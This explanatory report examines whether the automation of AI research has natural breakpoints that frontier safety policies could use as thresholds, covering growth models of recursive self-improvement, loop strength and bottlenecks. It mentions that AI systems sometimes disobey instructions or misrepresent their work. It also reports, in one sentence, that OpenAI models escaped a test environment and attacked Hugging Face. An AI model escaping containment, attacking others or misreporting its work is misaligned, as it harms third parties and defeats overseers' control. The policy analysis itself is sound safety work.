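# Candidate natural breakpoints in the automation of AI research

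## What a breakpoint is and why safety thresholds would use one

AI research automation is the share of artificial intelligence (AI) development work that AI systems do themselves. That share has risen gradually, and the leading AI companies aim to increase it further. A breakpoint is a point at which the behaviour of research automation changes in kind, not only in amount. Whether such a point exists matters because leading developers have published rules that call for stronger precautions once automation passes a stated threshold. If automation rises smoothly, it is hard to justify setting that threshold at one level rather than a slightly higher one.

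### What AI research consists of, and how machines take it over

Most AI research runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way to choose the text a model learns from. An engineer turns the idea into code, and the team tries it on small models because a full-sized trial would tie up too many chips. If the results look promising, the change goes into a training run, in which many chips adjust the model's internal settings over weeks or months. The team then evaluates the finished model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the results feed new ideas. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish "software" advances (better data, algorithms, code and research processes) from better chips. They expect software to matter more in the near term, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at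 once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

Automating part of this loop means giving some of its tasks to an AI system. The system may do as little as finish a line of code, or it may write a whole program for an engineer to check or run a batch of experiments overnight. Tasks that give quick feedback, such as writing a program that must pass tests, suit machines better than tasks that don't, such as choosing which research direction should get next year's chips. AI systems have therefore tended to take over short, checkable tasks before long, vague ones. In 2023, according to Chan and colleagues, they could complete AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and the best now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. They still sometimes disobey instructions, misrepresent their work or fail at a task, so people remain involved at many points in the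 loop.

The result is a gradual increase in automation. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That figure covers only code, one task among several, and nothing distinguishes 50% or 80% from the percentages just above and below it.

### What a safety threshold does

A frontier safety policy is a company's protocol for keeping the risks of its most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. The core of each policy is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model becomes able to do a certain thing. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at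 its "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time, and that classification led to stronger safeguards.

Three of these policies contain thresholds for AI research: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, which the company is now rewriting; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models. Some wordings specify a capability and others an amount of acceleration.

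| Threshold | Wording | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by substitution | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five | A capability |
| Anthropic, by acceleration | "Double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly owing in substantial part to automation | An amount of acceleration |
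| OpenAI, High | Impact equal to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | An amount of help |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | "A superhuman research-scientist agent" | A capability |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | A new model generation in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | An amount of acceleration |
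| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | An amount of acceleration, with no figure |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | A capability |

The consequences also differ. OpenAI requires tighter security controls at its High level, and at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends a level of protection against model theft for each of its thresholds, with the higher level for full automation. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development activity, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' tendencies systematically and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert party reviews.

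Anthropic measures its doubling against the rate of progress it would have expected, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI. A footnote gives an example in which computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective scale. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. On the same illustrative baseline, a year at OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Neither company derives its figure from a point at which anything special happens.

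The capability wordings look less arbitrary because "fully" doesn't require choosing a percentage. But the limits on cost still involve numbers. Anthropic would count models that cost several times as much as its staff, while Google requires rough parity. OpenAI's "superhuman" has a different weakness, which is that AI systems already beat people at some narrow research tasks. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing that kind of success from the kind it means.

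### Elasticity, diminishing returns and complementarity

Anthropic also warns in the footnote that doubling the input to research may not double the progress. The reasons, like most of the arguments about breakpoints, come from economics.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a café stays open 10% longer and sells 5% more coffee, the elasticity of its sales with respect to its hours is about one half.

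Diminishing returns set in when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. Research fields tend to use up their easy ideas, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where a steady pace of progress has required substantially more research labour over time.

Complementarity is the degree to which a process needs all its inputs together, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. For example, a second driver is little use to a family with one car. In AI research, the worry is that more thinking cannot make up for a shortage of experiments. A million AI researchers might come up with ideas quickly but then have to wait for chips to test them. A bottleneck task, which AI cannot yet do and whose slowness limits the whole process, has the same effect. Amdahl's law,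 a formula from computing, gives the size of this effect in the simplest case.

### Three things people call a break

A capability score might climb ten points a year for a decade, then thirty in one year because somebody found a much better training method, then ten a year again. This jump in the speed of progress may matter a great deal to the people who have to cope with it, but the underlying process is the same afterwards as before.

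Now suppose the score climbs twenty points a year from some date onwards. A chart would show this lasting change in trend but not its cause. The steeper line could come from research automation or from a company starting to buy chips much faster.

Another possible breakpoint is a change in what drives progress. AI progress has so far drawn on growing numbers of researchers and chips. If it would keep speeding up with both held fixed, it has become self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a series of growth models to find when this happens, which depends on whether loop strength (the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when existing algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent) exceeds one. Of the three events, this is the only one that is plainly a change in kind. It might leave no trace on the chart at the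 time, because staff and chips would still be growing, and an observer would have to work out what progress would have looked like without that growth.

The acceleration does not have to last either. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, the loop can weaken as a bottleneck begins to bind, which makes the acceleration a temporary growth spurt. They also distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from full automation. AI systems could do all AI research, and progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding good ideas rose quickly enough.

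The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) does not distinguish between these events. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s, extending the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines. In a research note for METR, two of the economists behind the growth models sort current usage into three meanings. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and writers on the forum LessWrong apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate keeps rising. Favaro and Clark, of Anthropic, use it to mean fully autonomous growth.

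These are three different dates. Feedback of some kind has existed in AI for a long time, but OpenAI wrote in a September 2026 post that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). OpenAI also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Its *Preparedness Framework* equates it with fully automated research. In its September proposal, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the term describes AI systems taking on a larger part of the development of their successors, which is a matter of degree. A rule that came into force "when RSI begins" would therefore have no agreed starting date, even within one company. The METR note abandons the term for technical purposes.

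### Does a threshold have to be natural?

There is a good case that a safety threshold does not need a natural breakpoint. Speed limits work even though driving at 50 kilometres an hour is barely different from driving at 49, and voting ages work in the same way. On this view, a developer could choose a number, publish it and keep to it.

An arbitrary threshold is hard to keep to. If twofold acceleration is no better justified as a threshold than two-and-a-half-fold, a company can always find a reason to move it, and that reason will sound most convincing when the threshold is blocking the company's next product. AI companies also write their own safety policies, so they can change the threshold themselves, which drivers can't do with a speed limit.

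Two policy changes give this reply some support. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to allow the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic's 2026 policy replaces that general promise with a narrower commitment to delay, which applies, for example, when the company has a significant lead. The stated reason is that if one developer stops alone, less careful developers may set the pace.

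Smaller edits to a threshold can also affect when a model would meet it. According to Anthropic's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the February 2026 threshold could be read as requiring either doubled progress or doubled researcher productivity, and in April the company settled on doubled progress. It considered this a clarification, not a significant change. But doubling productivity need not double progress, so a model would probably meet the threshold later under the reading Anthropic chose.

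None of this proves bad faith, and some changes make the frameworks stricter. When OpenAI announced its rewrite in August 2026, shortly after warning that a model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, it presented the work as part of a wider tightening of standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A natural breakpoint also would not prevent every kind of change. Anthropic's change to its pause commitment altered what follows from crossing a line, and a company can do that wherever the line sits. A natural breakpoint does give a reason to draw the line at one place rather than the one next to it, and rival companies or governments could accept that reason without bargaining over a figure. Where an outside body sets and enforces the rule, a conventional figure may work well. That arrangement is plausible,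 since GovAI notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Vague wording also leads to disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another of Fortune's sources, with the same published text to go on, thought the threshold might require a more severe class of vulnerability.

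### Four tests, and three candidates

A breakpoint used for a safety rule should be sharp, meaning that the change happens over a narrow range, as it does when water freezes.

A breakpoint should also stay the same whatever units one uses, as water freezes at the same temperature whether one measures it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. "Half of AI research" falls in different places depending on whether one counts lines of code, working hours or separate tasks, while "all" is the same point however one counts. Rates of progress have the same problem as "half", which is why Anthropic had to explain that twice the progress of a ninefold year is 81-fold, not the 18-fold a reader might assume.

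A breakpoint used as a safety threshold must also have large consequences when it is crossed. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This was a definite first, but it would make a poor safety threshold because it did not by itself change how AI research proceeds.

Finally, people have to be able to recognise a breakpoint early enough to act. OpenAI rightly classes its fivefold speed-up as a lagging indicator, because after three months at that pace a company would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. Google tries to get earlier warning through "alert thresholds", which flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It can still be hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude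 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

There are three main candidates. Full automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research at least as well as human researchers and at no greater cost. The onset of self-sustaining acceleration is the point from which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power do not grow. Superhuman coding is the point at which AI systems write software better than the best human engineers. It is a narrower milestone than the other two, and none of the three companies uses it as a threshold for AI research.

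## Growth theory: when AI progress sustains itself

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

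Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, yet after a hundred generations the latest is only about a fifth better than the first. An explosion depends on how much each generation adds and how long it takes, and Good did not establish either.

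The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different landmark in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called it the crossover, the point at which a system's own work begins to drive most of its further improvement. This definition leaves open how the pace of progress changes afterward. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a similar handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). They distinguish the question of whether progress later accelerates from the handover itself, how sudden it is, and the initial jump in speed.

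### More researchers against harder problems

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show what determines whether AI progress sustains itself. AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each system writes one paper a month. After enough papers, each system needs only half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many systems. At the start there is one system, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

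| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed triple each time | Papers needed double each time | Papers needed rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

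Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress fizzles out. If each needs exactly twice as many, growth is steady and exponential. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of such doublings would take eight months in total.

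The toy model covers only gains in efficiency, although software research also gives AI systems new abilities. In their fuller analysis, Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling of software if it raises the systems' total research output as much as doubling their efficiency would.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

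improvements per year = effort^λ × efficiency^(1−β)

Effort is the amount of research work, and efficiency is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power AI needs to reach a given level of capability. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much more progress researchers make when more of them work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many improvements. If it is 0.6, they produce only about 1.5 times as many, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if it is above zero, that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises.

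Dividing both sides by efficiency gives the growth rate:

growth rate = effort^λ ÷ efficiency^β

The growth rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction rise by the same factor. When research effort doubles, the top rises by a factor of 2^λ, and efficiency has to double λ/β times for the bottom to rise as much. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The definition uses cumulative effort because today's software builds on all earlier work, so doubling a company's research staff does not immediately double its software efficiency.

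Now suppose that AI supplies all the effort on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate then scales as efficiency^(λ−β), and since β equals λ/r, the exponent can also be written in terms of r:

growth rate ∝ efficiency^(λ × (1 − 1/r))

When λ is 1, the exponent is 1 − 1/r. If r is 1.2, the exponent is one sixth. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, and 1,024^(1/6) is about 3.2, so progress ends up about 3.2 times as fast as it began. If r is 0.8, the exponent is minus one quarter, and the same ten doublings slow progress to about 0.18 times its starting pace.

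Setting λ to 1 exaggerates both changes. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, puts λ at 0.3 to account for duplicated work and the chips that experiments need. With that value, ten doublings raise the pace only 1.4-fold at r = 1.2 and lower it to about 0.6 of its starting level at r = 0.8. A lower λ makes the change in pace more gradual, but r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

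Davidson and colleagues read population history as an earlier case of growth that feeds on itself in this way. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues expect every such acceleration to end as the system nears some limit, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

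### Loop strength and partial automation

The derivation above has AI doing all of the research, whereas today people and AI systems share it. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers the years in between. They trace two paths by which better algorithms today lead to more improvements tomorrow. On the direct path, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever does the research. In the equation above, the strength of this path is 1 − β. The other path runs through AI capabilities, since better algorithms produce more capable models and more capable models do more research. To find its strength, one multiplies the elasticities along the way. Progress is self-sustaining if the two paths together exceed one:

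direct feedback + (response of capabilities to efficiency × response of improvements to capabilities) > 1

The left-hand side is the loop strength. As an invented example, suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvements by 0.3%. The path through capabilities then has a strength of 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If direct feedback is 0.5, the total is 1.1, and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. Without help from AI, only the 0.5 would remain, and a fixed team of people would make slower and slower progress.

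Under full automation on fixed chips, this condition reduces to the rule about r. The path through capabilities has strength λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ. This exceeds one exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above one.

Before full automation, better software adds to only part of the research effort. If s is the percentage by which total research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%, loop strength is 1 − β + λs, which exceeds one when r × s is greater than one. This requires s to be above about 0.83 at r = 1.2, but only above 0.5 at r = 2, where progress could become self-sustaining while people still did a good deal of necessary work. At r = 0.8, progress would slow down even with s at 1.

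The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to s, because a bottleneck task can limit total research effort even when AI writes most of the code.

The analysis so far holds the stock of chips fixed. In practice, better AI earns money that buys chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues add terms for these economic loops to the condition for self-sustaining progress. A company could meet this expanded condition even if its software research alone would slow down. They expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Davidson and colleagues think software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration. They raise this to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chip factories too. These percentages leave out regulation and other human delays, and Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough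 research note.

### Why r above one is not an event

The parameter r describes how research responds to effort, whoever supplies the effort, so r = 1 is not the breakpoint, even though r matters so much after full automation. Eth and Davidson point out that r can be studied before full automation by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research. If r is 1.2 today, it may also have been 1.2 ten years ago. No self-sustaining acceleration followed, because more efficient software did not by itself bring in more researchers.

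The amount AI adds to research changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The event to look for is therefore loop strength passing one, which their rough calculation suggests has not yet happened. A high r makes this happen sooner, and an r below one may rule it out for software alone.

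The crossing point is mathematically exact, but crossing it changes very little. If loop strength is constant, the growth rate scales as efficiency^(loop strength − 1). Over ten doublings of efficiency, a loop strength of 1.02 speeds progress up by about 15%, and a loop strength of 0.98 slows it down by about 13%. A company moving between these two values would notice no break. Large consequences come only if loop strength climbs well above one and stays there, so this candidate meets the test of sharpness more easily than the test of consequences.

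People might also keep progress near the boundary. Eth and Davidson imagine a public that demands barriers when AI progress seems too fast and removes them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Exponential growth, which looks like an unlikely special case in the equations, could then last for some time.

Loop strength can also fall back below one. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts total computing use from 100 units to 55. Even if it needed no computing power at all, the other process would still use 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, this limit produces a growth spurt that stalls unless AI starts to speed up work on the other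 process. Growth also stalls when a process has little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve only by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results with few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, the basic structures of AI models.

### A simulation of what follows full automation

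Forethought's simulation begins on the day an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking that goes into research by 900. It assumes that the stock of chips then stays the same, that nobody stops for safety checks or legal review, and that each doubling of effective computing power (chips combined with algorithmic efficiency) adds as much capability as it has in recent years. Forethought uses a range of values for each of four quantities.

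| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel research doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The 900-fold increase in thinking yields a much smaller speed-up because of duplicated work and the fixed number of chips. Forethought used surveys of researchers and a simple growth equation to estimate speed-ups of 10-fold to 28-fold. It chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

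The estimate of how far software is from its limits is more speculative. Forethought compares the computing power that might train such a system with a rough estimate of what a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. It then guesses how far better data and learning methods could improve on the brain. This gives a range of 6 to 16 powers of ten, and recent AI progress has covered roughly one power of ten a year. As software approaches the limit, the simulation lowers r steadily to zero.

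Using many random draws, Forethought estimates a 57% chance that software improvements alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and an 18% chance that they would produce at least ten. The chances of the same progress in four months are 41% and 12%. A year of AI progress here means the combined gains from a year of better software and more computing power at recent rates. Forethought assumes that each contributed half, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

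The three-year result therefore doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. If software progress jumped to six times its old speed and stayed there, a company would make six years of software progress in a year. On Forethought's range, the chance of a jump at least that large is about 60%, so a simulation with r fixed at exactly one would reach the three-year mark about as often as the full simulation does. Fitting ten years of progress into one depends more on acceleration. Without it, the jump would have to be at least 20-fold. The chance of that is about 17%, and in many of those cases software would reach its limits first.

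If every quantity takes its median value, r falls below one about a sixth of the way to the limits. Progress speeds up somewhat after the jump, then gradually slows down again. This is far from the runaway growth that "explosion" suggests, though the company would still be progressing several times as fast as before.

The jump happens whether r is above or below one, because it comes from a large one-time addition to research effort. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so this counts as a fizzle. Even so, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, which they think may be similar to the yearly gain that leading AI systems now get from software and hardware combined. A safety rule that applied only to self-sustaining acceleration would not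 cover this case, even though the systems would already match human researchers.

The sudden jump results partly from where the simulation starts. In a variant, Forethought lets AI speed up research gradually over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year stays almost the same, at 59%, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Forethought attributes the rise to the more favourable values it used in this variant for r and the distance to the limits. The variant suggests that a large acceleration can begin gradually, so it may not be recognisable as a step on a chart.

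Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. One doubtful assumption is that r declines evenly all the way to the limits. It could collapse much earlier if further improvements needed experiments too large for the fixed stock of chips, or it could stay high until software was almost perfect. The simulation also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. If it can't, progress could slow much sooner.

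### How steep the curve can become

In the growth equation, if loop strength stays constant at a value above one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The curve rises toward infinity as it approaches a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become infinite, since some limit would intervene. But he shows that even approaching a singularity is harder than the equation implies.

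Part of the problem is that the equation raises efficiency to a power. Improvements per year could instead scale with efficiency multiplied by its logarithm, for example if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. Efficiency would then grow faster than any exponential but remain finite on every date. Ord considers this a narrow case, because even slightly stronger diminishing returns would prevent it.

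His main argument concerns what he calls generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if each discovery helped with research immediately, but a real company may need months to train the next model. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of progress, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains.

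However, if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough, small gains are sufficient, provided that they add up without limit. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers that double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over after four years.

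Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but a better training process takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades. The quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would soon run out if nothing else changed.

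He considers it plausible that progress will go through four phases. It is exponential at first, at a human pace. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the generation time. When the generation time can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as capabilities near a ceiling. The self-sustaining acceleration is the second phase, a transition between two steady rates of growth.

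Forethought considered a related problem in a variant of its model where the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely changed. But that variant lets training times keep shrinking for as long as progress accelerates, while Ord's argument depends on a minimum training time. How much the two analyses disagree depends on how low that minimum is. If a company could cut a training run from months to days, most of the acceleration in Forethought's model might take place before the minimum had much effect.

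Ord also shows that a period in which loop strength exceeds one is only limited evidence that growth is heading for a singularity. That depends on how improvements respond to efficiency over the whole future course of growth. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, the growth rate would be rising, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues also treat their condition as local, but argue that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

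Another difficulty is that the shape of a growth curve depends on the units. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Ord notes that AI capability can similarly grow faster than any exponential on one scale but not on the logarithm of that scale. A singularity would appear on both scales, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

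Self-sustaining acceleration thus passes the test of units only if everyone agrees on what to measure. Algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable choice because computing power saved is a physical quantity. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues treat the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, as a logarithm, so a constant gain in points each year counts as exponential growth even though it is a straight line on a chart of the index.

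Slower forms of growth may still be unsafe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, the world would get a decade of human-paced progress every year.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Loop strength describes algorithms, and faster progress in algorithms need not spread to everything AI can do. The loop requires only that AI gets better at finding improvements to AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that affect the economy. They concede that the distinction is too sharp, since a narrow acceleration would probably also cover mathematics, much of programming and other work that a computer can check.

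Whether broad capabilities accelerate depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for this:

loop strength + change in the response of broad capabilities > 1

The added term is the percentage by which the response of broad capabilities changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If loop strength is 1.1 and the response does not change, algorithms and broad capabilities both accelerate. If the response falls by 0.2% for every 1% rise in efficiency, the total is 0.9, so algorithms still accelerate but the growth of broad capabilities slows.

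A shortage of data could cause such a fall. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might be enough to produce models that are superhuman at improving algorithms. Those models could still lack good training data for practical work in other areas. Ord raises a similar doubt. Much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers, and he suggests that performance on work that no program can score cleanly may level off even with unlimited effective computing power.

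A shortage of chips can also limit how much better algorithms improve a model's capabilities. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, an algorithm is useful only up to the scale of the computing power available for training. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more chips. Past improvements in algorithms have helped most at large scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large training runs because their stock of chips kept multiplying. Human or AI researchers with a fixed stock might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs.

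Narrow progress could also help in other areas. An AI system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would help with work where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They imagine solutions to long-standing mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", so a company whose algorithms were improving faster and faster might not have reached it if the gains were narrow.

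## Growth theory: whether automating the last human task makes a difference

Amdahl's law gives the simplest reason to treat full automation as a natural breakpoint. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot use extra processors limit how much those processors can speed it up. Similarly, suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does that work instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI can do 99 days' worth, the limit is a hundredfold, and if it can do everything, the law sets no limit.

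In general, if AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people do:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

When s is very large, the second term is close to zero and the speed-up is about 1/(1 − p). Automating the last 1% of the work then increases the speed-up more than automating the first 99%, which is why automating the last human task looks like a break.

That conclusion holds only if AI is almost infinitely fast. If AI works 30 times as fast as people, automating 90% of the work gives a speed-up of 7.7, automating 99% gives 23, and automating everything gives 30. Automating the last 1% therefore increases the project's speed by less than a third.

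The share p also has to be a share of working time, which can be far lower than the share of code that AI writes.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a version of the argument for whole economies. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as a further stage in automating both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. They found that AI could in principle lead to a growth singularity but that, according to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

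Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these bottlenecks "weak links". Every task in their model is essential, so even infinite output from 99% of the tasks produces only a finite total. Applying the model to the past, they find that better machines raised output mainly because firms kept giving them new tasks. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, almost all of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their actual rate on the tasks they already did.

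Jones and Tonetti then simulate three futures. In one, machines eventually do everything, and income becomes infinite in finite time. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people become more productive. The third lies in between. Despite these different endings, output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years. Growth speeds up, but in the main simulation output is only 4% higher after twenty years than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher after forty.

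In this simulation, whether the last task is automated determines where the economy ends up but has almost no effect on the first 75 years. However, the numbers come from a draft that Jones and Tonetti label very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how much firms had automated in each industry. The simulation also covers a whole economy, in which machine productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than human productivity. AI software improves much faster than that, so in AI research the three paths might separate within years.

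### How much research people and AI can do together

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that three quantities matter within a single field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026) builds a model of AI research around these quantities in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

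Tadepalli, an economist at GovAI, objects that the usual growth equation treats research effort as a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. More students, or more copies of a weak AI system, add work only to tasks they can already do.

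Research capacity in the model is the most research that a company can get from its people and its chips. It depends on the amount of human labour (L), the amount of AI labour (X, counted as an equivalent number of researchers), and the share of tasks that AI can do (α). People can do any task, and the company divides both kinds of labour among the tasks in the most productive way.

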